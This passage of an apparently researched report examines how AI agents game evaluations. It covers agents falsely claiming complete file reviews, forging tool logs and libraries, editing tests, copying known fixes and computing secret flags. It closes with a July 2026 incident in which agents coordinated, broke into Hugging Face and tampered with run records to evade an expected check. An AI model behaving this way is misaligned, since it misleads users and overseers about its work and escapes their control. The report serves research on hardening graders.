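OverclaimBench, by Smyth and colleagues, has five tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. In each task, the agent must review between 100 and 519 files, all of which fit into the models' working memory. The researchers ran 12 models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

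Coverage was measured from logs of the agents' tool calls. A file counted as opened if a tool's output contained at least one line that appeared in no other file. Seeing only the file's name didn't count, but the measure was still generous to the agents because one line was enough. Even so, 67.9% of the reviews were incomplete, and 80.4% of those were misleading. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have done a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

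A model judge compared each report with the coverage figures. Its task was easier than that of Advani's judges because it received a list of the files the agent had and hadn't opened, and only had to decide whether the report was consistent with that list.

Smyth and colleagues also planted one to four serious defects in each set of files. The table shows how often the agents failed to report them.

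| What the agent did | Chances to report a defect | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opened every file | 1,055 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 478 | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 650 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 1,237 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed defects even more often, partly because many of them were working on the proof task, where defects were especially hard to find. Reading the relevant lines mattered most. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time if they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time if they hadn't. A false claim makes the omission more dangerous because the reader has no reason to check again.

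In a separate experiment with six models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are additional agents that handle part of a task. Subagents raised the average share of files opened from 87% to 97% and the share of defects reported from 50% to 70%. Fewer reviews were incomplete, but 94% of the incomplete ones were misleading, compared with 81% without subagents.

### What a tool log assumes

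A tool log is better evidence than an agent's report because the log comes from the *harness*, the software around the model that carries out its tool calls and returns the results. An agent can write that it has read a file without opening it, but it can't see the file's contents unless the harness fetches them, and the harness can log everything it fetches. A good log is therefore close to an index (a signal that can't be faked) for the narrow claim that the agent received certain text.

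This works only if the log is complete. Some of the coding tools in OverclaimBench stored the subagents' activity separately, so Smyth and colleagues had to collect those records before measuring coverage. Otherwise they would have counted files as unopened even though a subagent had read them.

The agent must also be unable to forge log entries. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation organization METR into the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Some of the agents involved expected a grader to inspect their transcripts and experimented with altering them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A log that the agent can write to is therefore little better as evidence than its closing message. The harness should record the calls itself and store them where the agent can't reach them.

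Even an accurate log can support the wrong conclusion. An agent that knew OverclaimBench's rule could use a single command to print one distinctive line from each file and get credit for opening them all. This requires only knowledge of the grader, or level 4 access. Agents can also get credit for opening files they have only partly read without intending to exploit the rule. In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agents read less than half of the distinctive lines.

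An agent can also read a text without checking it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual approval. In some runs the model approved the proof and restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the difference. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. A log would correctly show that the model had received the whole proof, but it couldn't establish that the model had looked for errors. The specification gap is wide here because the user wanted the model to find errors.

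### Coding agents' reports in everyday work

Benchmarks use invented tasks, so their rates may not apply to ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* compared 435 reports from developers' real conversations with coding agents with the records of the preceding work. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. This share covers all reports, not only those on failed tasks, so it isn't comparable with Advani's percentages. The conversations come from public projects whose developers chose to share their logs, and other projects may differ.

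Many false claims came with real evidence. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the change the user was waiting for had not arrived. Another agent uploaded a fix to a website and reported that the site was "deployed and healthy." The health check had passed, but it had tested the older version, and the new one had not started yet. In both cases the evidence was reliable but not relevant to the claim, a distinction auditors also make.

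False reports also take up time. In a separate set of cases where users challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 more user messages and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

The study also tested GPT-6 Astra as a judge by giving it the reports and the work records and asking it to find unfaithful claims. With a simple request, the model found 60% of them. With guidance based on common kinds of false claim, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. These results look much better than those of Advani's judges, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the newer model, because the job was also different. The model compared individual claims with records and didn't have to decide whether a whole task had succeeded. Human annotators had used the same records to decide which claims were false, so the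 test doesn't measure how accurate the judge would be with a forged or incomplete log.

### Side effects that nobody checked

An agent that makes the requested change correctly may also have changed something else. Software engineers call the requested result the *postcondition* and the requirement to change nothing else the *frame condition*. Abrich found that AppWorld's tests were much stronger at checking the postcondition than the frame condition.

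In the work-dinner task, for example, Abrich repeated the last payment request, so that one coworker received it twice. The tests still passed the run because they matched requests to recipients without counting them. The same thing happened in a task about adding songs to a queue. Adding a test of the number of new records to each task caught the duplicates without rejecting any correct run. But one real agent had also started playing music without being asked, and both the old and the new tests accepted that.

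Abrich found a different weakness in WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks in the business software ServiceNow. A script on the page sets a flag if the agent changes a form field that isn't part of the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which clears the flag. When the grader ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. Checking after every step caught some extra changes, but not text the agent entered just before submitting.

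None of this required access to the grader, so moving the grader to another machine wouldn't help. These examples don't show how common such errors are, because Abrich read the graders' code and designed changes to exploit it. The errors can still affect training. If the duplicate request earns the same reward as the correct run, training won't teach the agent to avoid it.

Stricter graders compare the whole system before and after the run. In *LegacyWorld* (2026), which tests agents on older office software, the grader for a dental-records program compares two snapshots of the database and accepts only the intended changes. *MAC-Bench* (2026) tested its grader with 36 deliberately faulty results, and the grader rejected all of them. Some of the faulty results left related records inconsistent, such as a housing transfer that still listed the old apartment, and others altered protected notes.

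Such checks cover only the data someone chose to monitor. A snapshot of a patient database won't show that the agent emailed a patient's details to the wrong person. Strict comparisons can also reject harmless differences, so designers have to decide which changes to allow.

### The right result by the wrong route

An agent can also misbehave on the way to a correct final state. In *EnvOpt*, the agent lost no reward for its false delivery report because the grader checked the selected clips, the delivery receipt and the catalogue, but not the conversation. τ²-bench partly addresses this by checking whether the agent gave the customer the essential information, but an agent could still pass while making false statements about other things.

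Agents can also break rules in their actions. Suppose an airline's policy allows refunds only for certain tickets, and an agent issues one without checking the ticket. If the customer happens to qualify, the database ends up correct, but the next customer may not qualify. Cao, Driouich and Thomas call such cases "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026). According to Advani, they found procedural violations, including skipped policy checks and fabricated communications, in 27–78% of the runs that τ-bench had counted as successes. Their method relies partly on model judges, so the exact figures are uncertain.

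A lucky guess can pass in the same way. *EnvOpt* describes a task in which a customer asks to cancel a booking without making clear which one. An agent that guessed correctly could pass an early version of the check. One AI agent caught this flaw in review, and another revised the task to require clarifying the request and retrieving the invoice before canceling.

Catching this kind of misconduct requires a record of the agent's actions as well as the final result. τ²-bench has an optional check that looks for required actions in the record of a run, but it doesn't detect forbidden ones. In another *EnvOpt* task, the agent has to archive some files before deleting the originals. The improved grader compares all the final files with the expected set and also checks the order of the actions. An agent that reads a file into its context, deletes it and only then writes the archive can leave the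 same final files, but a crash between the deletion and the write would have lost the file's contents. Only the log distinguishes this run from a correct one, so the grader is only as reliable as the log.

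## Coding benchmarks: test suites and where they run

A state check works when designers can write down the correct final state in advance. They usually can't do that for software, because many different programs can fix the same bug. A grader for coding tasks therefore runs the agent's code and checks how it behaves. These checks form a *test suite*, and AI companies use passes to score agents on benchmarks and to reward them in training.

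### How a test suite grades a code change

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe the usual design. Each task comes from a real bug or feature request in public software that the developers have since dealt with. The agent gets a written description and a copy of the software from before the change. It works in a container, which is an isolated environment with everything the software needs to run. The agent's edits form its *patch*. The grader then does the following:

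1. It adds tests that the agent hasn't seen.
2. It runs the tests that failed before the developers' own fix and should now pass.
3. It runs other tests that passed before and should still pass.
4. It reads the printed results and accepts the patch only if every listed test passed.

As a basic check on the grader, the developers' own fix (the *reference patch*) must pass and an empty patch must fail. Ideally, the grader would also pass every other correct patch and fail every wrong one. Dan and colleagues had to repair or remove 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier version of the benchmark. In 141 of them, the tests required something the instructions never mentioned, so an agent could follow the instructions exactly and still fail.

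A test suite is much better evidence than an agent's report because it runs the actual program. But the grader's verdict depends on a few lines of output that list which tests passed, so anything that can change those lines can change the verdict.

### When the tests run beside the agent's files

Besides the test file, a test run depends on a program to execute the code, libraries, configuration files and a tool that collects the results. If the agent could have changed any of these, a pass may reflect that change rather than a working patch.

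SWE-Bench Pro's original grader ran in the container the agent had just used. It restored the test files but not the other programs in the container. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could pass by replacing a program the tests relied on, without editing any of the software's source code.

Real agents did something similar when they couldn't download a library. Gemini 3.8 Flash forged library files or their records in three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and Inkling also forged a library version. The agents may only have wanted to get the software running. In every case, the tests passed in the agent's container but failed when Dan and colleagues applied the patch to a fresh copy, because the forged files weren't part of the patch.

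Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, looked for such weaknesses systematically. They built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark computes its scores, search for eight classes of flaw, and build an attack that scores well without attempting any task. The attack may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

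| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share files or a running program |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the reference solution |
| Untrusted code | The grader executes something the agent wrote |
| Manipulable judge | The agent's text can contain instructions that a model judge follows |
| Loose matching | The right keyword is enough to pass |
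| Gaps in the logic | The grader doesn't check part of the task |
| Misplaced trust | The grader accepts results that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers or network access that it doesn't need |

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. Poor isolation and misplaced trust were the most damaging flaws, because one attack often worked on every task in a benchmark. These results show what an agent could do, but they don't measure how often agents do it, since BenchJack was used to search for attacks and could analyze each benchmark's code first.

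Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent patch the flaws. Almost all the original attacks stopped working, but new ones often succeeded, and the share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds of attack and repair, that share was below 10% on these four. On two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, BenchJack found no more attacks, though some may remain. Patches were easy to get around where the agent and the grader ran in the same process, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the design itself had to change.

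### What locking the grader achieves

In *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), Atinafu and Cohen gave agents three machine-learning tasks, such as predicting credit risk, and asked them to improve a model's score. The script that computed the score was in the agent's workspace. In about half of the runs, the agent changed how the script calculated or reported the score. These changes had no effect when an untouched copy of the script outside the workspace computed the score.

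That result is close to true by definition, since the agent could no longer edit the script that determined its score. Locking the grader also increased the typical running time by 25–31%, which is a more informative finding. With the grader locked, a scripted attack that read the hidden test data during training still succeeded every time until Atinafu and Cohen also blocked access to that data.

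The study is weak evidence of how often current agents tamper with graders, because it used two small, old models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5. The tampering rate was one half for both models, and two agent designs each supplied half of the runs, so one design may account for most of the tampering.

Thaman tested 13 more capable models in an ordinary setup and a hardened one. The ordinary setup kept some of the grader's files next to the task files, as many public benchmarks do. The hardened setup protected the grader's files, restricted what the agent could read, checked intermediate steps and randomized some intermediate results. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8% with hardening, while task success barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%). Used alone, protecting the grader's files and tightening its input checks reduced exploits by 41.5%, and restricting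 file access reduced them by 36.9%.

Exploits were more common on harder versions of the tasks, even though the same shortcuts were available. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder versions and 12 on the standard ones. This fits the earlier condition for honest work, since faking becomes more attractive as honest solutions take more work. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on hard ones.

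### Tests that no honest solution can pass

It is often hard to tell whether an agent passed a test honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing tests so that they contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. Agents are told to follow the instructions, and to stop and explain if a test is wrong, so any pass is fake.

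GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible software-repair tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or that changed how the test compared values.

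Hiding the tests reduced the pass rate on the impossible tasks to almost zero, since an agent can't tailor its code to a wrong answer it doesn't know about. But it also made agents less successful on the original, possible tasks, presumably because tests help programmers find their mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored performance on the original tasks, though agents could still write code that recognized the tests.

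Letting agents stop and flag a task for human attention also reduced fake passes. On the contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. These models are from 2025, so the exact rates are out of date, but the method still works for any model because a pass on an impossible task can be identified as fake without a judge.

### Attack, repair and check

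Securing a grader by hand takes work for every benchmark, and designers may miss flaws that a more capable agent would find. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a weaker model could find and repair such flaws before a stronger one exploited them. The main experiment used 102 command-line tasks from the Terminal Bench benchmark.

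The first step was to separate the agent's workspace from the grader's. A program ran a known solution and recorded which files the solution changed. The grader then ran in a fresh environment that received only those files from the agent's workspace. The agent could no longer reach the grader directly, but it still wrote the files that the grader examined.

The weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then went through up to 15 rounds of attack and repair on each task:

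1. An attacking agent read the grader's source code and tried to pass without doing the task.
2. If it succeeded, a repairing agent studied the attack and changed the grader, the agent's environment or the list of files to copy.
3. A reviewer rejected repairs that weakened the checks or changed what the task required.
4. The new grader had to accept known honest solutions, and another agent had to solve the task from the original instructions alone.
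5. If the repair passed these checks, the next attack targeted the repaired version.

One task, a bug fix in the astronomy library Astropy, shows why several rounds were useful. Separation alone meant copying the whole program folder, so the agent could replace the genuine tests with its own. The first repair copied only the file that needed fixing and added tests that the agent couldn't replace. Later attacks interfered with the functions that compared results, made up answers for the test cases or ended the tests early, and each led to another repair. In the final evaluation, Claude Opus 5 failed in all three attempts to fake this task, but it succeeded all three times against a version with only one repair, based on attacks collected beforehand.

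Zeng and colleagues evaluated the graders with stronger models that had taken no part in the repairs. The table shows how often Opus 5 faked a pass when told to, with and without access to the grader's source code. It made three attempts per task in each condition. The last column shows how often it passed when it attempted the task honestly.

| Grader | Fake passes without the source | Fake passes with the source | Honest passes |
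| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separated | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Separated and repaired | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Repaired without separation | 33.3% | 92.8% | 91.2% |

Separation and repair were each effective alone against an agent without the source, and much more effective together. Neither did much alone against an agent that had the source. Without separation, the agent can still interfere with the repaired grader, and without repairs, it can study the weak check and satisfy it.

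Without the checks on each repair, fake passes with the source fell a little further, to 57.5%, but honest passes fell to 71.2%, because some repairs rejected correct work. In one task, a proposed repair accepted all 11 known solutions but failed to copy a file that a new honest solution needed. The agent that solved the task afresh exposed the mistake.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports similar problems with automatic repairs. A language model wrote new tests to block fakes, but 61.9% of them rejected the reference patch. A model judge rated seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. A repair is therefore much more trustworthy if someone has run it against both correct and faked work.

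### Knowing the grader and changing it

In the experiment, access to the grader's source code raised Opus 5's success by 29 percentage points before the agent and grader were separated, and by 66 points afterward. An agent that can interfere with a grader often doesn't need to know exactly how the grader works, because general tricks are enough. Once it can only submit files, it benefits much more from knowing which properties of those files the grader checks.

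Publicly documented attacks also became much less effective. When Zeng and colleagues described these attacks to Opus 5, it succeeded in 95.4% of attempts on the original graders, 18.3% after separation, and 5.2% after both separation and repair. With repair alone, it still succeeded in 82%.

The comparison doesn't perfectly separate the effect of what the agent knows from the effect of what it can change. As in the Astropy task, the first list of copied files was deliberately generous, so some files could still affect the tests in the new environment. When Zeng and colleagues ran all the repairs without letting the list change, Opus 5 with the source succeeded in 86.6% of attempts, compared with 63.1% when the list could change. So part of the benefit of repair came from further reducing what the agent could change.

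Keeping a grader's source code secret helps, but it is an unreliable defense. Benchmarks often publish their graders, and a model can learn how a grader behaves from the scores it receives in training, even if it never sees the code. On the scale of access, an isolated grader protects against an agent at level 3, which shares a machine with an ordinary grader. Many of these graders were still easy for an agent at level 4 to fool.

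It is much less certain that the repairs will work against future models. Encouragingly, repairs by a weaker model worked against a stronger one, and the same approach also reduced fakes by GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the experiment covers only gaps between existing models, and a more capable model could find a kind of attack that neither Luna nor Opus 5 found. More rounds may not solve this. When Opus 5 had the source, its success rate fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, but only from 67.0% to 63.1% in the last five.

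Rajan shows how much the attacker matters. Claude Sonnet 4 found patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference patch on 22.4% of 49 tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them on 57.8% of the same tasks. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives, but the tests hadn't changed, so the increase came from the attacker. A measured rate of fake passes depends on both the grader and the attacker, so a better attacker can make it out of date.

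Opus 5 was also told to cheat, so the 12.1% rate doesn't show how often it fakes tasks in ordinary use. A language model was used to identify the fake passes, so the figures include some error in both directions.

### Measured speed as a signal

Some coding tasks require the agent to write a faster program. In KernelBench, for example, agents write programs for graphics processors that must produce correct results more quickly than a reference program. Speed looks hard to fake because a program's running time depends physically on what it does. If the agent can't affect the clock, the measured time is close to an index.

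As Zhong, Segal and colleagues explain in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), the original KernelBench grader didn't meet that condition. The clock ran in the same process as the agent's code, so the code could change the reported time. The score was the reference program's time divided by the submitted program's time, so an agent could also raise it by slowing down the reference. One such attack produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times.

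An earlier version of the attack-and-repair loop reduced the success rate of publicly documented attacks on KernelBench from 62% to zero. On Terminal Bench, it reduced the rate only from 50% to 39%. One likely reason is that all KernelBench tasks share a grader, so a repair for one task protects the others. Each Terminal Bench task has its own tests, so many flaws need separate repairs.

Zeng and colleagues moved the clock to a separate process and tested 53 KernelBench tasks. When Opus 5 didn't have the grader's source code, this change cut its success rate at faking from 93.1% to 3.1%, and further repairs cut it to zero. When it had the source code, it still succeeded in 92.5% of attempts after the clock was moved and 81.1% after the repairs.

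Even with a reliable clock, a program can be fast because it skips part of the computation, and it will pass if the correctness check doesn't detect the omission. Speed is good evidence only when there is also a strong check that the program produced the right results. There is also a specification gap, because a program that is fast on one processor with the tested input sizes may be slow on other processors or with other sizes.

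### When the correct answer is copied

Better tests can't detect solution contamination, where the agent finds a correct patch instead of writing one, because the patch does fix the bug. As NIST points out, an agent can often look up the fix for an old bug, which it couldn't do for a new bug that nobody has fixed yet.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain used an AI auditor to read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor found that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it found it in the software's version history, which included changes made after the bug.

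When Cursor removed the history and restricted web access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score changed by less than one point. Opus 4.8 may have been better than Opus 4.6 at finding answers, or more likely to look for them.

The 14-point drop is much smaller than the share of copied solutions would suggest. If 63% of the passes were copied, copying accounted for about 55 of the original 87 points, so Opus 4.8 could apparently solve most of those tasks without copying. Dan and colleagues found something similar with a model that had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked the site, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. A copied pass doesn't show whether the agent could have solved the task itself.

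Many other benchmarks have had the same weakness. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, found that agents could copy solutions on all four agent benchmarks it used. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified, which was contaminated, with SWE-Bench Pro. Four months later, Cursor found widespread copying on SWE-Bench Pro too.

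An agent can also copy a solution to recover from failure. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes an agent that accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover. The agent found a GitHub access key in its environment, identified the public benchmark the task came from and downloaded the solution. A model judge found some form of reward hacking in 24 of the 500 passes it examined, concentrated in 10 of the 89 tasks.

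The main defense is to control what the agent can reach. Dan and colleagues removed later changes from the version history and blocked all network traffic except to the model. In one run, Gemini disguised a download request as traffic to the model, but the block stopped it. Such restrictions can't prevent a model from using a solution it memorized during training. New or private tasks are better protection against that.

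### Wrong programs that pass

Even if the grader is isolated and the agent writes its own patch, the tests check only some of the program's behavior. Rajan attacked 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2 after the benchmark had been extensively repaired, and wrong patches passed the tests on 23 of them. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another was supposed to add a security setting that rejected unsafe arguments, but it rejected only the two that the tests used.

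*TestJack* (2026) describes a less obvious case from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The task was to move readers' notes from one book record to another without losing notes that conflicted with existing ones. A correct program leaves each conflicting note in place, counts it as a failure and moves the rest. The test used only one note, which did conflict, so it didn't check the requirement to move the others. A wrong patch passed, even though the test inspected the real database and accurately reported what had happened to that note.

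Estimates of how often passing patches contain errors vary widely. Rajan confirmed errors in 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) from leading models on the coding benchmark DeepSWE. According to Rajan, TestJack rejected 43.5% of passing runs on the same benchmark. The two audits used different models and runs, but their results probably differ mainly because they counted different things as errors.

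Rajan first found that 542 patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on something the instructions mentioned, but model reviewers then excluded most of them as harmless or uncertain. TestJack counted a run as wrong if it failed a new test that the reference passed. That rule can reject a valid alternative, while Rajan's strict review can miss real errors. The true share is probably between 0.9% and 43.5%, and the evidence doesn't narrow that range much.

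These errors also affect training. Rajan examined 873 training examples for a coding model, all selected because their patches passed the tests. Model reviewers judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong. One of those patches detected the random numbers that the tests used and looked up the expected answers in a table in its code.

### Whether any fixed grader can last

*The Verification Horizon*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as agents become more capable. More capable agents find more ways to earn the reward without doing the task, so the grader has to keep changing.

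The team supports this partly with Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior meets a nontrivial requirement. A grader can avoid this limit by rejecting programs it can't verify. It may then reject some correct work, but it doesn't have to accept wrong work, so the theorem doesn't show that every grader can be fooled.

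The team trained a coding model with a monitor that read the full record of each run and penalized suspicious behavior, such as looking up the original fix. Across three coding benchmarks, the share of runs that passed the tests but triggered the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

The same monitor both shaped the training and decided what counted as a hack, which weakens this result as evidence that a grader can be fixed. The model may have learned to solve more tasks honestly, to cheat in ways the monitor didn't recognize, or both. The share of runs that passed the tests, including suspicious ones, fell from about 69% to 61%. We would expect that drop if the model had given up some successful shortcuts, but it doesn't rule out hidden ones.

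The team also updated the monitor, regularly reviewing new runs and adding patterns as the model found new shortcuts. The result therefore supports the team's view that graders must keep changing, and shows that updating them can be worthwhile.

Some well-designed graders have withstood attempts to fool them. Rajan gave an agent an hour per task to fool the graders of Terminal-Bench-Science, which check scientific results such as fitted measurements. It fooled none of the graders on the 61 tasks it finished, but it wasn't allowed to read the tests or tamper with the grading. When Rajan corrupted correct results, 5 of 40 graders accepted some that were clearly wrong, so a grader that withstood the agent's attack wasn't necessarily sound.

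Keeping the grader outside the agent's container is likely to work for longer than repairing individual tests, which only blocks attacks that someone has already found. Separation blocks every attack that requires changing the grader, including unknown ones, unless the agent can break out of its container. It never protects against a wrong answer that the tests accept.

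## The ExploitGym security test: a secret string as proof of success

A test suite can pass a wrong program because it checks only part of what the program does. Tests of hacking skill often use a simpler signal. The designers put a secret string, the *flag*, where only someone who has broken into the system should be able to read it. The agent passes by submitting the string. Contests for human hackers have long worked this way.

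*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 such tasks, built from real security flaws in ordinary programs, in the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers and in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to turn the flaw into an *exploit*, an attack that runs commands with privileges the attacker shouldn't have. The flag is on a separate target system, and the agent has no permitted way to read it.

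### Why a flag looks hard to fake

If the flag is a random 128-bit value, a single guess is right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A machine making a trillion guesses per second since the Big Bang would have had about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it. The grader just compares two strings, so the agent can't pass by persuading a judge or satisfying an incomplete set of tests.

Guessing fails in practice too. CAISI, the AI testing center at NIST, searched the records of 14 models on Cybench, a set of 40 flag tasks. Every model tried to guess at least one flag, and none succeeded.

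Requiring a secret can also be stricter than looking for traces of an attack. CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, used to pass some database attacks if a certain command appeared in the log, even if the command never ran. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang changed the nine affected tasks to require data from a specific column of the database. Agents' success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

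A flag proves success only if the agent cannot compute its value or find it elsewhere, and can read it only by the route the designers intended.

### Real break-ins by another route

In ExploitGym, agents often obtained the flag, a secret string, without using the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues therefore counted a run as a success only if the agent submitted the correct flag and a model judge found that it had used that flaw.

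| Model | Flags | Successes | Flags by another route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Three other models | 38 | 23 | 15 |

Agents got more than a third of the flags by a route other than the given flaw. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. Less often, it decided that the given flaw was useless and searched for a new one. Most of these agents had really broken into the target, so their flags were good evidence of hacking skill. But a software maintainer who wanted to know how dangerous the given flaw was would learn little from them.

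A successful exploit also leaves a specification gap, because the main experiment switched off standard defenses that real systems use. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with those defenses on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

The judges did much better here than Advani's judges did on customer-service runs. Human experts labeled 58 runs, and a judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58, while one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. The question was narrower, and the judges had the exploit files as well as the full record of the run. But their verdicts depend on that record being genuine.

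### Flags that an agent can compute

Designers can compute each task's flag with a keyed code such as an HMAC (hash-based message authentication code) instead of storing a separate random flag for every task. An HMAC turns a message and a secret key into a fixed-length string. Anyone with the key can compute the string for a new message immediately, but nobody can practically predict it without the key.

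The flag's secrecy depends entirely on the key, because the rest of the calculation is public. If an agent knows everything except *s* bits of the key, it can guess the flag with probability 2⁻ˢ, however long the flag is. A key drawn from about a million possibilities gives *s* = 20, so a 128-bit flag is no harder to guess than a 20-bit one. If the designers leave the key at a known default value, *s* is zero and the agent can calculate the flag without guessing.

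### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking skill, with some safeguards switched off. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did from about 1,300 run records and more than 70,000 messages and files.

Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, because a flaw may only let an attacker crash a program, and it can be hard to tell in advance whether it allows more. According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, ExploitGym's designers estimate that 60–70% of the tasks are solvable with the standard defenses off. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, which is less than the 30–40% that the designers' estimate implies are unsolvable. The estimate may be too pessimistic,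 or agents may have obtained some correct flags without using the intended flaw.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but on July 8 some of them began leaving messages for one another in a shared software service. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed there, and an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

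Within hours, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags. An agent that had extracted a real flag confirmed that their method gave the same value. The agents could then calculate the flag for any of their tasks without attacking the target.

The agents didn't think a computed flag would be enough to pass. They concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the grader would also read their run records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Some warned newcomers not to look at the computed flags, because the records would show that they had seen them. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up a check of the run records, so the computed flags would have passed.

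The agents therefore looked for ways to get a fake past the check they expected. They went beyond their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. About 700 agents took part. They recognized that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. Four days later, OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own tests. Some agents also tampered with their run records, though OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

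The earlier condition for honest work helps explain this behavior. The task was impossible and faking success took almost no effort, so only the agents' belief that they might get caught could deter them. They believed in a check that didn't exist, which kept them from the easy fake but also led them to put far more effort into a harmful one.

### Two accounts of the motive

In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution for ExploitGym and reported that they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. In its August technical report, OpenAI likewise wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Hugging Face's findings are consistent with this. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the only customer assets the agents accessed were five datasets of solutions to ExploitGym and a related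 benchmark, CyberGym.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the grader. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them. Greenblatt's (2026) short summary, which has the same title as the full investigation, lists getting specific solutions among the agents' other reasons.

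METR's account fits the order of events better, because the agents could already compute flags more than two days before the attack began. It also draws on the agents' written reasoning, while the list of stolen datasets shows only what they took. But the evidence isn't conclusive. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI models to read the records. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two involved in the attack. The motives also overlap, since a worked solution could help an agent make it look as if it had earned a flag honestly.

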